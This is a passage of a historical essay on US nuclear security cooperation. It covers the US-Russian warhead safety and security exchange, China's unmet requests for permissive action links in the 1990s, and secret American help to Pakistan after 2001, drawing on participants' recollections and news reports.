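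Most of the public evidence about the exchange comes from the people who ran it. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) contains the recollections of 22 of them, gathered for *Doomed to Cooperate*, a history of the two countries' laboratories. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, one of the American weapon laboratories, when the work began. Nearly all of the 22 remember the exchange fondly, so their complaints are probably more informative than their praise.

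### Armored blankets and plutonium containers

In late 1991, Congress created the Nunn-Lugar program, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help the former Soviet states move, store and dismantle their weapons safely. The program could initially draw up to $400 million from the Pentagon's budget. Viktor Mikhailov, who soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy, led a delegation to Washington that November. According to David Nokes of Sandia, Mikhailov mainly wanted emergency response equipment and containers for plutonium.

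In May 1992 Sandia showed Russian visitors a blanket made of Kevlar, the fiber used in bulletproof vests. A photograph in *Nuclear Weapons*, a short online history of the collaboration, shows a Sandia engineer pointing to where the blanket had stopped a bullet. Such a blanket is about as separable from a warhead's design as a seat belt is from a car's, because it can cover a warhead in transit without anyone telling the Americans how the warhead works.

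The plutonium containers were more complicated. They had to survive crashes and fires with the core of a dismantled warhead inside, so the designers needed to know how large the Russian cores were and how much heat they gave off. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project at Sandia, called these "delicate issues". In December 1992, Rady Ilkaev of the weapon institute at Sarov brought a delegation to Sandia to review the specifications and the first impact and fire tests. Russia received a batch of about 28,000 storage containers in 1996.

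By 2012, the Nunn-Lugar program's official tally of strategic warheads deactivated across the former Soviet Union had passed 7,500. The tally measures disarmament and doesn't show how much safer the remaining warheads became.

The laboratories did not keep the two kinds of help strictly apart. Yuri Barmakov directed VNIIA, the Moscow institute that is Russia's counterpart to Sandia. He said his staff thought of all of it as working with the Americans. Rodion Voznyuk, of the weapon institute at Snezhinsk, admitted that the laboratories had disguised some of their early joint projects as Nunn-Lugar work because only Nunn-Lugar had money.

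### How the weapon scientists came to know each other

Some of these specialists had worked together before the Soviet Union collapsed. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured the yield, or explosive power, of a nuclear test. One method used cables near the explosion to track its shock wave. Soviet specialists worried that the cables would also pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed something about the device, and at first they could not explain the problem without revealing part of the secret. Filtering out the high-frequency signals, which the measurement did not need, solved the problem.

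Evgeny Avrorin, a senior scientist at Snezhinsk, thought the most important result of the experiment was the trust it created. Paul White of Los Alamos had met Soviet specialists at the Geneva negotiations over the experiment. Both men attended the first meeting on warhead safety and security, in Ekaterinburg in July 1993. Avrorin led about 30 Russians, and White was one of six Americans. Their hosts shouted "Colleagues!" in greeting when the Americans reached the top of the stairs.

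Kassianova and Hecker (2023), in *The Human Dimension*, call such personal relationships integral to the cooperation. Friendships from 1988 plausibly were, but they cannot explain all of it. Voznyuk had expected the experiment to be a one-off and its importance to fade, and Nokes, who led the early American effort, came to it by accident after a career in weaponry. Ilkaev partly attributed the fast start to the approval of both countries' top leaders, which cut through most of the bureaucracy. The experiment may have mattered most as practice, since Avrorin said it taught the two sides to work together at the edge of classified subjects.

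The Russians also had their own reasons. Ilkaev said the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 had persuaded most of their weapon specialists that rules and discipline were not enough and that they needed technical safeguards against human error. He acknowledged that the Americans were ahead in such safeguards. Russia was also about to move many warheads by road and rail, which made accidents more likely. Olga Vorontsova, who worked at Sarov, also cited the danger of terrorist insiders, which had been unthinkable in Soviet times.

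During the December 1992 visit, the Russians asked to talk about problems with taking warheads apart. White reported this to Washington and got no answer for months. The American laboratories therefore went ahead with workshops. They had permission from the State and Energy departments, but there was no formal agreement between the governments. Nokes remembered that a few officials in Washington were willing to approve the work and nobody was willing to refuse it. Roger Hagengruber, a Sandia vice president, set up a $1 million account to pay for an office and the first joint work. By the end of September 1993, the laboratories had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in total.

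### What the 1994 agreement allowed

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and Mikhailov signed the formal agreement in Moscow on December 16, 1994. The *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) limited exchanges to unclassified information. Either side could mark information as sensitive, and the other then had to protect it and could not pass it to a third country without consent. A steering committee from the two countries' energy and defense ministries approved the work by consensus, so either government could block any of it.

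The agreement covered safety and security during dismantlement, and ways to protect warheads "through external means", such as equipment on the container. It also let both countries assess published information about warhead design and recommend criteria for what should be published. They both wanted to keep knowledge of warhead design from others. Unlike France under negative guidance, neither country had to submit its designs for the other's comments.

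Vorontsova wrote that the specialists sorted their knowledge into three categories: what they could not exchange under any conditions, what American and Russian specialists could share only with each other, and what they could share with anyone. The exchange dealt mainly with the second category, and she counted the procedures for handling it among the program's achievements.

A workshop at Sarov in June 2000 showed how valuable a single unclassified fact could be. The high explosive in some warheads sticks to the parts around it, which makes dismantling dangerous. Specialists from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapon laboratory, explained that they dissolved it with a common solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide. The Russians announced that the United States "has given us a gift". The solvent helps a country dismantle warheads, and it is hard to see how it would help anyone build better ones.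 Yet this was the first formal workshop to address the Russians' dismantlement problems directly, seven and a half years after they first raised them.

The American delegation left Sarov confident that Russian safety rules for dismantling weapons, including the paperwork, were as strict as American ones. Americans had formed much the same view of French practice in the 1970s.

### Watching a warhead in its container: TOBOS

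TOBOS was the exchange's largest effort to protect Russian warheads in storage and in transit. The name is a Russian abbreviation for technologies to make hazardous systems safe, though the project was mostly about security. It used sensors to monitor a warhead's container and alert guards if someone tampered with it. Unlike a PAL, it would not stop a thief from arming the weapon.

The Russian military would have found a finished American system hard to accept, however well it worked. Its sensors would have monitored warheads in some of Russia's most secret buildings, and Russian officers would have had to trust that the American electronics sent data to nobody else. The measuring cables had raised a similar suspicion in 1988. The system also had to fit the way Russian crews moved and guarded warheads, but the Russians could not fully describe those procedures because the agreement was limited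 to unclassified information.

Russian weapon institutes and companies therefore designed their own system, called AMIS, while Sandia developed an American one, the T-1. VNIIA tested a T-1 in Moscow and Sandia tested an AMIS. Andrey Sviridov, who worked on the project at VNIIA, said that both systems worked and did much the same job. Each side could learn from the other's equipment without installing it around its own weapons.

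They also needed somewhere to test a whole storage system without using a real warhead store. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes the mock-up that VNIIA opened in southern Moscow in December 1999 with Sandia's support. It reproduced the operations of a Russian military store in unclassified form, so American engineers could work on the equipment without seeing a real store.

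In the demonstration, a truck brings a container into the first room, where a crane lifts it off. Staff wheel it into a second room, inspect it, check what it holds, attach a monitoring device and enter it in the inventory. They then move it to its assigned place in a vault. From then on, the device regularly reports the container's condition to an alarm station in the building and to VNIIA's main laboratory about 15 kilometers away.

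Engineers could test one sensor, then a group of sensors, then the complete system, and change the layout cheaply when something did not work. Russian officers could watch the tests and raise objections. Mann and colleagues wanted to be sure the equipment did not interfere with normal operations and was not too difficult for soldiers to use in the field. Russian officers could judge both better than anyone at Sandia.

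TOBOS then took the Russian system to a Defense Ministry research center in the north of St. Petersburg, where specialists tested versions for storage, trucks and trains. The 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian military that looks after nuclear warheads, had offered the site and took part in the tests. Sviridov said the ministry later worked on introducing some of the technology at its facilities. His account is better evidence of use than any for the French talks, although he did not say how many warheads the technology covered.

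### Fears on both sides

Vladimir Rogachev, who signed Sarov's first contract under the exchange, recalled that some Russian agencies balked at the agreement. Asking for help risked exposing the Russians' weak points, as it had for the French. When Mikhailov approved a lecture tour of American laboratories by the veteran designer Arkady Brish, he told Brish to explain broad approaches and leave out the details. The early workshops helped by showing security officials that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. Vorontsova said the workshops also reassured her side that neither country had a critical advantage in its designs.

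Russian officials wanted the exchange to be mutual. Lev Ryabev, Mikhailov's deputy, told the Americans that there would be suspicion if only one country benefited. A country is less exposed when both sides describe their difficulties than when it only asks for help.

Many American officials still regarded Russia as an enemy and worried about giving away technology. After a meeting between Mikhailov and O'Leary, the Russians believed that the United States would supply fast modern computers to help them maintain their warheads without nuclear tests. The State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer. Such computers can help engineers check whether an old warhead is still safe, but they can also help with weapon design. Freedman said the refusal remained a sore point for years.

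Ryabev acknowledged that joint research in computing and physics gave Russia no practical solutions for warheads but had a good effect on the scientists who maintained them. The Clinton administration deliberately accepted some of this effect. Its March 1996 directive on the cooperation aimed, among other things, to sustain the competence of the people responsible for both countries' stockpiles, because the administration had decided that incompetent Russian weapon scientists were a danger to Americans as well.

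American critics also charged that aid let Russia spend its own money on modernizing its forces. This charge applied more to cash contracts than to blankets. Hagengruber said that Sandia spent at least 80 percent of the government money it received for the work inside Russia, and Barmakov admitted that money was one of his institute's first reasons for taking part.

The charge is strongest if Russia would otherwise have paid for the same work, but it probably would not have paid for much of it in the 1990s. The exchange was supposed to have Russian funding too, but Vorontsova said the country's finances made this impossible. Sarov did pay for some projects from its own funds. The early projects were also too small to free much money for new missiles.

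Another reason to keep Russian weapon scientists employed was the risk that they would go to work for countries such as North Korea. Once, when Ilkaev was visiting the United States, the Russian embassy faxed him a news story about weapon scientists taken off a plane apparently bound for North Korea. He replied, "Well, we know it isn't any of us."

### How the cooperation ended

When the two governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added warhead dismantlement in a statement that White called deliberately ambiguous. This allowed transparency work, which developed ways for one country to confirm that the other had dismantled its weapons. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the governments added more than 36 counterterrorism projects. Funding increased and more laboratories joined, many with no background in weapons.

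Several of the Americans in Hecker's roundtable thought that the program went wrong at this point. Robert Huelskamp of Sandia attributed this to the loss of a single-minded focus on safety and security, and White said that transparency drew attention away from both. Transparency work also brought the specialists closer to secret information. Voznyuk recalled that the authorities rejected a proposal to model dismantlement on computers. Neither government has ever used the transparency methods in practice.

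Relations were also deteriorating for other reasons. Hagengruber complained that companies and former officials had tried to profit from the work, and that broken promises and "nuclear tourism" had made the Russian security service more opposed to it. By the early 2000s, Barmakov's institute needed the money less and had become more interested in the science, just as the joint work was slowing down.

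In 2003, politicians told Voznyuk's institute to sign no new contracts, and the agreement expired in 2005. The United States proposed additional documents on intellectual property and liability in 2006, and the two sides spent much of the next two years on legal details. By then there were no new projects, and Sandia finished winding up the old ones by 2009. Vorontsova thought that the program had exhausted its original aims but had shown that sensitive cooperation was possible without political friendship.

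Some contact continued. In November 2012, Seager presented *Monitoring and Verifying Warheads*, which set out Sandia's thinking on the subject, to a joint meeting of the Russian and American academies of sciences in Moscow (Seager 2012). The main Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia lapsed in 2013, and a narrower arrangement replaced it. At the end of 2014, after Russia's annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations, Moscow told Washington that it would stop most of the remaining joint work on securing nuclear material.

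By 2026 no public program had replaced the warhead exchange. In *Nuclear Weapons*, Nokes and White note that the people who built these contacts are growing old and some have died. They write that younger specialists, without a place to meet, are not forming the relationships the two countries would need if either had to ask the other for help.

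## China asks for weapon locks in the 1990s and does not get them

In the 1990s Chinese weapon scientists repeatedly asked the United States for permissive action links (PALs), and the United States declined. The two countries' weapon laboratories worked together later in the decade, mainly on guarding nuclear material and verifying treaties. That work ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

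Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos promoted the Chinese exchange, as he had the Russian one. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he still thinks it was the right course, so his explanation of why it failed deserves some caution.

### An old request becomes urgent

China had first asked for help with PALs in 1982, when Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Western visitor to see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Agnew took the request back to Washington, where Energy Department officials told him that the Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. He thought the refusal very shortsighted.

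The Tiananmen crisis gave China a stronger reason to ask for weapon locks. In the spring of 1989 protesters filled Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and the leadership sent in the army to crush them. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001) reports that Chinese scientists later spoke of splits in the military during the crisis, which had made them more aware that someone might take control of a nuclear weapon without authority. Guards and procedures protect weapons only if soldiers obey orders, and soldiers in a divided army might not obey them.

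The scientists made their request to Danny Stillman, who ran the Los Alamos division that analyzed foreign nuclear programs for American intelligence agencies. In 1988 he took five Chinese visitors on a picnic in New Mexico, and he later pressed for an invitation to China. Coll counts nine trips between the spring of 1990 and the summer of 1999, some after Stillman had retired. The Chinese wanted older PAL technology, which would make their bombs safer without risking the security of American ones. "Every trip, they asked for that," Stillman said.

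### What the visits revealed

China let the Americans see a lot. Hecker recalls that five of them visited Lop Nur in June 1990, and that the Chinese knew that only two were weapon scientists. The other three were connected with intelligence analysis. Stillman took notes and photographs on each trip and reported to an American debriefer afterward. According to AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

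China had several reasons for such openness. Coll writes that it was trying to rebuild ties after Tiananmen, and Stillman thought the scientists also wanted to brag about what they had built. Hecker believes they were most interested in how American laboratories trained people and organized research. The request for locks could still have been sincere, and Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official in the Clinton administration, told Coll he thought the Chinese interest was real.

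In February 1994 a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. It included General Qian Shaojun, a senior defense science official, and Hu Side, who soon became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The Chinese also asked to see the Nevada Test Site, since Americans had seen China's test site at Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused.

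That year, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently did not use insensitive high explosive. They also did not seem to be "one-point safe", a term for weapons that produce no significant nuclear yield if the explosive goes off at a single point by accident. When Hecker went to China in October, his hosts were interested in working together on weapon safety. They also said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make safety improvements.

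That same week, without telling Hecker, China tested a device at Lop Nur. Hecker cites later research by Hui Zhang, a Harvard physicist, who found that this test helped China develop advanced warheads and eventually missiles that could carry several of them. China did not claim to have demonstrated insensitive explosive until July 1996. The same series of tests thus made Chinese warheads safer and smaller, so an American official had good reason to ask what cooperation on "safety" would include.

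### Help with nuclear material

The formal exchange began in July 1994 with a letter from Robert Einhorn of the State Department. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's China programs, explains in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that Einhorn wanted to limit the initial work to arms control and nonproliferation. After Hecker returned from his October trip, he recommended adding weapon safety, but the State Department kept the program narrow. Officials from six government bodies supervised the program, which sent no money to China.

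Workshops started in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The main project was a June 1998 demonstration near Beijing of how to protect nuclear material in a vault. The Chinese provided the building, the material and instruments for measuring it. The Americans provided sensors, a computer that displayed alarms, and accounting software. Such a system can alert guards when somebody enters the vault and show managers whether any material is missing. Other projects dealt with export controls and with modeling how material spreads through the atmosphere, which can help detect nuclear tests. Prindle's list of current and proposed projects includes no PALs or environmental sensing devices (ESDs), and nothing else that goes inside a weapon.

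Material accounting is highly separable, because a storekeeper can detect missing plutonium without knowing how a warhead uses it. But it did little about the danger the Chinese had described to Stillman, that a rebellious officer might seize a finished bomb. Accounting was also a minor concern for the people who had asked for locks. Hu later told Hecker that only about 100 of his academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks.

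### Why a lock was so hard to share

China's request for older technology was a sensible attempt to address the American fear that explaining a PAL would show how to defeat one. But an old lock might work on the same principles as locks still in American service, and one outdated enough for the United States to share safely might also be easy for a Chinese thief to bypass. Campbell recalled "a big debate" in Washington about how far to go.

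Hecker writes that most of Washington was also concerned about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. President George H. W. Bush had suspended arms sales to China after Tiananmen, so any administration that later supplied parts for Chinese nuclear weapons could expect hard questions from Congress and the press. Gary Schmitt, a former White House intelligence analyst, told Coll that Americans could not take part in such exchanges without giving something away.

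China was cautious too. In 1996 the Americans proposed that the two countries study vibrations from mining together, so that monitors of a nuclear test ban would not confuse mine blasts with weapon tests. According to Prindle, China's nuclear testing institute refused because it feared that the data would help outsiders work out the power of past Chinese tests. The Americans had shown interest in this in 1982, when Agnew brought rock samples home from Lop Nur so that Los Alamos could study how the ground there carried shock waves.

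A lock inside a warhead would have raised much greater security concerns than a seismometer near a mine. Chinese engineers would have had to check an American lock for hidden functions, and they might have had to describe the weapon's electronics to the Americans to make it fit. They could have avoided both problems by learning the technology and building their own locks, but that would probably have been riskier for the United States, which would have had to explain more about how PALs worked.

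The Soviet Union had needed only the general idea of a PAL in 1963. By 1990 that idea was no longer secret, so China was asking for the technical details, which the United States had never given the Soviets.

The two sides also lacked a common vocabulary. Coll's article calls PALs "safety locks", although they are security technology. Campbell said the Chinese were interested in "what they called positive control". American specialists sometimes use that phrase to mean that weapons will fire when leaders give the order, and sometimes that nobody may fire them without an order. PALs serve only the second purpose, so an American who had the first in mind might have thought China wanted help making its weapons easier to use.

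In June 1998 Chinese scientists were still reviewing a joint glossary of terms for protecting and accounting for nuclear material. The delay does not prove distrust, since a glossary can take a long time even between friendly countries. But the two countries had been discussing nuclear material since the 1980s and had hardly begun to discuss weapon locks.

### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican from California, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to include espionage at the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a modern American warhead for submarine missiles, and some information about six other warheads.

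The Select Committee finished a classified report in January 1999 and published an unclassified version in May. It concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use it in its next long-range missiles. It also judged that Chinese spies had concentrated on four American laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, were running the exchange.

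By then the *New York Times* had reported a major theft of secrets from Los Alamos, and the government had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese American scientist who worked there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized for how he had been treated. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious but says nobody has proved the sensational claims of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

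Chinese government officials in Beijing responded by having a professional web surfer download technical details of American warheads in front of television cameras (Laris, 1999, *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data*). The demonstration suggested that some of the supposed secrets were public, but it did not rule out theft by China.

American experts disagreed with the committee mainly about how much China had gained. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence. It agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, and thought this had probably sped up parts of its weapon development. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no effect yet on China's deployed missiles. A group of Stanford scholars was harsher, saying that the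 committee had got some important facts wrong and drawn unwarranted conclusions.

The case against the exchange itself was weaker. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a paper from Livermore, rejects the suggestion that scientists had met without supervision and says elaborate controls had been in place from the start. Prindle had described close government oversight before the scandal broke. The Congressional Research Service's *China* puts the suspected loss of the W88 design in the 1980s, so workshops that started in 1996 could not have caused it. However, Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978.

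Jeremiah's panel recommended a separate study of the laboratory contacts because they might be valuable for safety and control over weapons. Instead, Congress and government agencies strongly discouraged the contacts. China then broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

### Too little time or too much politics

Hecker had hoped to start with basic science and move on to weapon safety once the scientists trusted each other. On this view, the exchange ended before it could reach weapon safety, because the Cox report appeared barely three years after the first workshop. The comparison with Russia gives this argument some support, since years of earlier contact had helped specialists there discuss sensitive subjects.

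But politics explains more of what happened. The United States had already refused to share PALs in the early 1980s, when the two governments were cooperating against the Soviet Union, and in 1994 the State Department kept weapon safety out of the new exchange. The Cox report came too late to have caused either decision. Another ten years of harmless joint work might have changed minds in Washington, but the later attempts to revive the exchange make that doubtful.

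In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapon complex, wrote to General Qian to propose resuming cooperation. Qian wanted another letter saying that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. He and Hu had personal reasons to insist, because many people in China believed the Cox report and thought their country's famous weapon scientists had stolen their achievements. The Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Officials who could not agree that the United States had gained anything from a program on guarding nuclear material were very unlikely to approve sharing weapon locks.

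### Chinese locks and American contacts since then

Coll writes that China had turned to Russia for PAL technology by the mid-1990s. In 1994, Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department only that China "may have" received such help. Hecker later found signs that Chinese and Russian weapon institutes had cooperated for a long time, starting in 1992, but they seem to have worked mainly on weapon science rather than safety or security. His 2026 account contains nothing more definite about Russian help with locks, and the public still doesn't know what kind of locks, if any, Chinese warheads have.

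The question has become more important as China's arsenal has grown. Hecker estimates that China has perhaps 600 warheads, and the U.S. government expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. He also describes the force as moving toward greater readiness, which would leave China less able to rely on careful handling alone.

American help continued on the civilian side. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 a nuclear security training center they had developed together opened in Beijing. Hecker believes that Chinese civilian specialists passed the methods on to the weapon complex and that security improved at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he admits that the Americans lost the direct contact that might have let them check.

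In 2014 Hui Zhang called for the laboratories to resume their exchange, starting with less sensitive work (Nextgov, *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*, 2014). Chinese officials now want the two governments to stabilize their political relationship before they take up nuclear issues, according to Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024). Hecker, by contrast, had wanted scientists to build trust before politicians trusted each other. In July 2026 he described military and technical cooperation between the two countries on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent".

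## Secret help for Pakistan's nuclear security after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States secretly helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. As with China, it did not supply permissive action links (PALs). *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007), a New York Times article, put the cost at almost $100 million over six years. Much of the public record comes from unnamed Americans and from Pakistani officials who wanted to reassure foreigners. These sources disagree about basic facts, such as what equipment Pakistan accepted and whether American experts explained how PALs work.

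### A new arsenal next to Afghanistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India did. Until then, according to *Islamabad's Nuclear Posture*, its armed forces had no real doctrine for using such weapons, and command over them was loosely organized. In October 1999 the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, overthrew the elected government. Lewis (2007) recalls in *No PALs For Paks* that a friend wrote an op-ed that year arguing that the coup showed why Washington should declassify basic information about permissive action links (PALs). A PAL might have stopped a colonel from using a weapon during the confusion, though it would not have stopped Musharraf, who already ran the army.

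After Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, the Clinton administration debated sharing security techniques. It still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons, and helping to secure them would have suggested that the United States had accepted them. Grotto and Hammer report in *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan* that a "Liaison Committee" of American and Pakistani scientists nonetheless met in 2000 to help Pakistan create secure codes for controlling its arsenal.

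After September 11, news spread that two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Abdul Majeed, had met Osama bin Laden that summer. Both admitted speaking with him but denied telling him anything sensitive, according to Luongo and Salik's *Building Confidence in Pakistan's Nuclear Security*. American officials also feared that the Taliban would look for Pakistan's weapons once the United States invaded Afghanistan. In October 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell went to Islamabad and offered help.

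Pakistan's leaders were also worried about the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) describes reports that Musharraf moved the arsenal to at least six new secret locations as the Americans prepared to attack the Taliban. His government did not know whether the United States would also strike Pakistan's nuclear sites if Pakistan refused to cooperate. Grotto and Hammer, however, write that Powell's deputy, Richard Armitage, pressed Musharraf to move warheads to safer places. Both accounts could be true, since Musharraf could have been hiding warheads from both terrorists and the Americans.

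### Fences, detectors and training

Much of the money went to physical security. Fences slow outside attackers, and cameras and intrusion detectors show guards where attackers are trying to get in. Night-vision goggles help guards defend a site after dark. Helicopters can bring reinforcements or follow a stolen truck, and identification systems keep employees out of buildings they aren't authorized to enter.

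Most of this equipment does little against a trusted employee who works inside. Detectors for nuclear material help, because they can raise an alarm when someone carries uranium or plutonium out through a gate or a port. But they would not have stopped Mahmood or Majeed, who could have given bin Laden knowledge rather than nuclear material.

The United States therefore also offered its personnel reliability program as a model, and Pakistan adapted lessons from it. The program checks whether people who work with nuclear weapons are stable and trustworthy. According to Luongo and Salik, three Pakistani intelligence agencies and the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that runs the arsenal, clear each person for sensitive work. They look into the person's family, education and politics, and repeat the check every two years or when the person changes jobs. Pakistan reportedly also asked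 for help finding other work for retired scientists. The United States was apparently noncommittal, even though both of the men who had met bin Laden were retired.

Pakistani staff trained in the United States, and the U.S. government paid for a training center in Pakistan. The center was supposed to open in 2007, but that November American officials said it was far from finished.

All of this could be kept largely separate from weapon design, since a fence protects a weapons site in the same way it protects a bank. But to judge whether a fence was effective, a donor had to ask where it was and what it surrounded, and Pakistan did not want to say.

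The two governments also described the equipment differently. The Americans who spoke to Sanger and Broad said it was for protecting warheads and laboratories. Pakistan's Foreign Office, in a statement reported in Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), called the help "rudimentary training and ideas" and said the detection equipment was basic and meant to stop smuggling through ports and other exits. Feroz Khan, a former director in Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, writes in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* that the division accepted training but declined technology it found intrusive. He thought Pakistan was unlikely to accept foreign sensors at its sensitive sites, though it might accept them at places such as bridges over the Indus. Pakistani officials had political reasons to play the help down, but if Khan is right about sensors, Pakistan may never have used some of the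 most useful devices to guard weapons.

### Why Pakistan got no American locks

The Bush administration debated offering Pakistan permissive action links (PALs) and decided against it. Its lawyers concluded that the transfer would break American and international law. Fences and radiation detectors were easier to defend legally because, unlike PALs, they have uses outside weapons.

Some officials also feared that a PAL would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, an objection that had also counted against China's request. Many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to offer the locks anyway, because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Harold Agnew, who had carried China's request to Washington in 1982, told Sanger and Broad that "anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this".

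Pakistan objected too, because its officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable Pakistani weapons. The fear was technically reasonable, since a dishonest supplier would only have to make the lock respond to a second signal, unknown to the owner, that permanently disabled the warhead. Pakistani engineers might not have found such a feature by taking a lock apart, because designers build PALs to resist disassembly and a hidden function in a microchip is hard to find even in a laboratory. Pakistan might have discovered the deception only when its weapons failed in a war.

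An American lock would also have required Pakistan to give up secrets. Feroz Khan writes that the transfer would work only if the recipient shared details of its weapon design, and that no country does so. Pakistan was more willing to accept training and ideas. A general explanation of how a PAL works would have avoided both problems, because Pakistani engineers could have built their own lock without showing the warhead to outsiders. The Kennedy administration had offered Moscow roughly this kind of explanation.

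The Americans may have given Pakistan such an explanation. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) reports that Robert Windrem, an NBC producer, said American and Pakistani sources had told him of "table top" discussions about the mechanics and logic of PALs. In a November 2007 article for MSNBC, he went further and wrote that the United States had provided technology and training in 2003 so that Pakistan could develop the locks. Lewis, by contrast, thought the Times report had established that the United States had not shared PAL technology. Sanger and Broad wrote that, according to officials, the United States had in the past shared ideas about such safeguards but not technologies. They did not say which countries had received the ideas. These accounts are mostly consistent if American experts explained the principle but handed over no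 device, though Pakistan insists that it developed its locks alone.

Windrem thought it hardly mattered for security whether Pakistan received ideas or devices, because a country that can build a bomb can easily make a PAL. That is probably too optimistic, since Pakistani engineers, like Soviet ones, would have had difficulty placing the lock where a thief could not bypass it.

### Whether locks would have made the arsenal readier to fire

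Feroz Khan also raises the objection that PALs can encourage a country to deploy its weapons. Some American officials had made the same objection to Soviet locks. In peacetime Pakistan keeps its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft. Samar Mubarakmand, who led the team that carried out the 1998 tests, has said that Pakistan stores each weapon in three or four parts at three or four places. Someone who breaks into one of these stores does not get a working bomb. If the generals trusted their locks, they might keep complete weapons beside the missiles, which would make a false alarm during a crisis with India more dangerous.

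The counterargument is that Pakistan would assemble its weapons in a crisis with or without locks. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division, said this could happen very quickly. Without locks, scattered units could then fire the weapons without a code, perhaps while fighting disrupted their contact with headquarters.

Past crises only partly support the reply. Former Clinton administration officials have said that the Pakistani military began preparing missiles for nuclear use during the 1999 Kargil conflict with India. But the Congressional Research Service found no reports that Pakistan had joined warheads to missiles or aircraft, even during the high alerts of 2001 and 2002. Storing weapons in parts can also help a thief, who may find the nuclear core alone easier to carry off and has more sites to target.

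The reply is still the stronger argument, because Pakistan had reasons to increase its readiness that were unrelated to American locks. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of 60 kilometers, meant to deter a sudden Indian attack with conventional forces. It would have to be close to the fighting to be useful. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told senators in 2016 that battlefield nuclear weapons "cannot be made as secure" when deployed. A former Pakistani official said that year that Pakistan had not deployed them. Washington's refusal to share PALs did not keep Pakistan from developing weapons that are hard to control. But Pakistan says it had its own locks by then, and these may have made its generals more comfortable with such weapons, so the case doesn't fully test the argument.

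### Pakistan's own code locks

Mubarakmand said on Pakistani television in 2004 that every warhead now had a code lock, and Kidwai confirmed this publicly in 2006. According to Luongo and Salik, at least two people, and perhaps three in some cases, must authenticate the codes that release the weapons. The locks would complement the practice of storing weapons in parts, since they matter most once soldiers have assembled a weapon.

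These claims come from men who were responsible for the weapons and wanted to calm foreign fears. Mubarakmand spoke soon after the world learned that A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist celebrated for his part in Pakistan's bomb program, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Salik, like Feroz Khan, had worked in the Strategic Plans Division. A skeptical reply to his article with Luongo, published by the Arms Control Association, pointed out that Pakistan had been unable to protect its constitution from military coups. Coups matter because the locks depend on an intact chain of command, but they do not show that the locks are missing or badly made.

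### Three years without publication

The Times knew details of the program for more than three years before publishing them. The Bush administration had asked it to wait, arguing that disclosure could hurt the effort to secure the weapons, and the editors agreed. When the newspaper reopened the matter in November 2007, during a political crisis in Pakistan, the White House dropped its request. A spokesman quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press said that details had come out over time and there was no point in still objecting.

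Musharraf had good reason to want secrecy. Some of his domestic opponents were violently anti-American, and he had said publicly that Pakistan allowed no foreign intrusion in its nuclear facilities. When Times journalists making a documentary in about 2005 asked him about American equipment and training, he said he didn't know the details. Washington may have had a reason for secrecy too, because if its experts had discussed PALs with Pakistan, publicity would have raised the question of whether they had broken the law.

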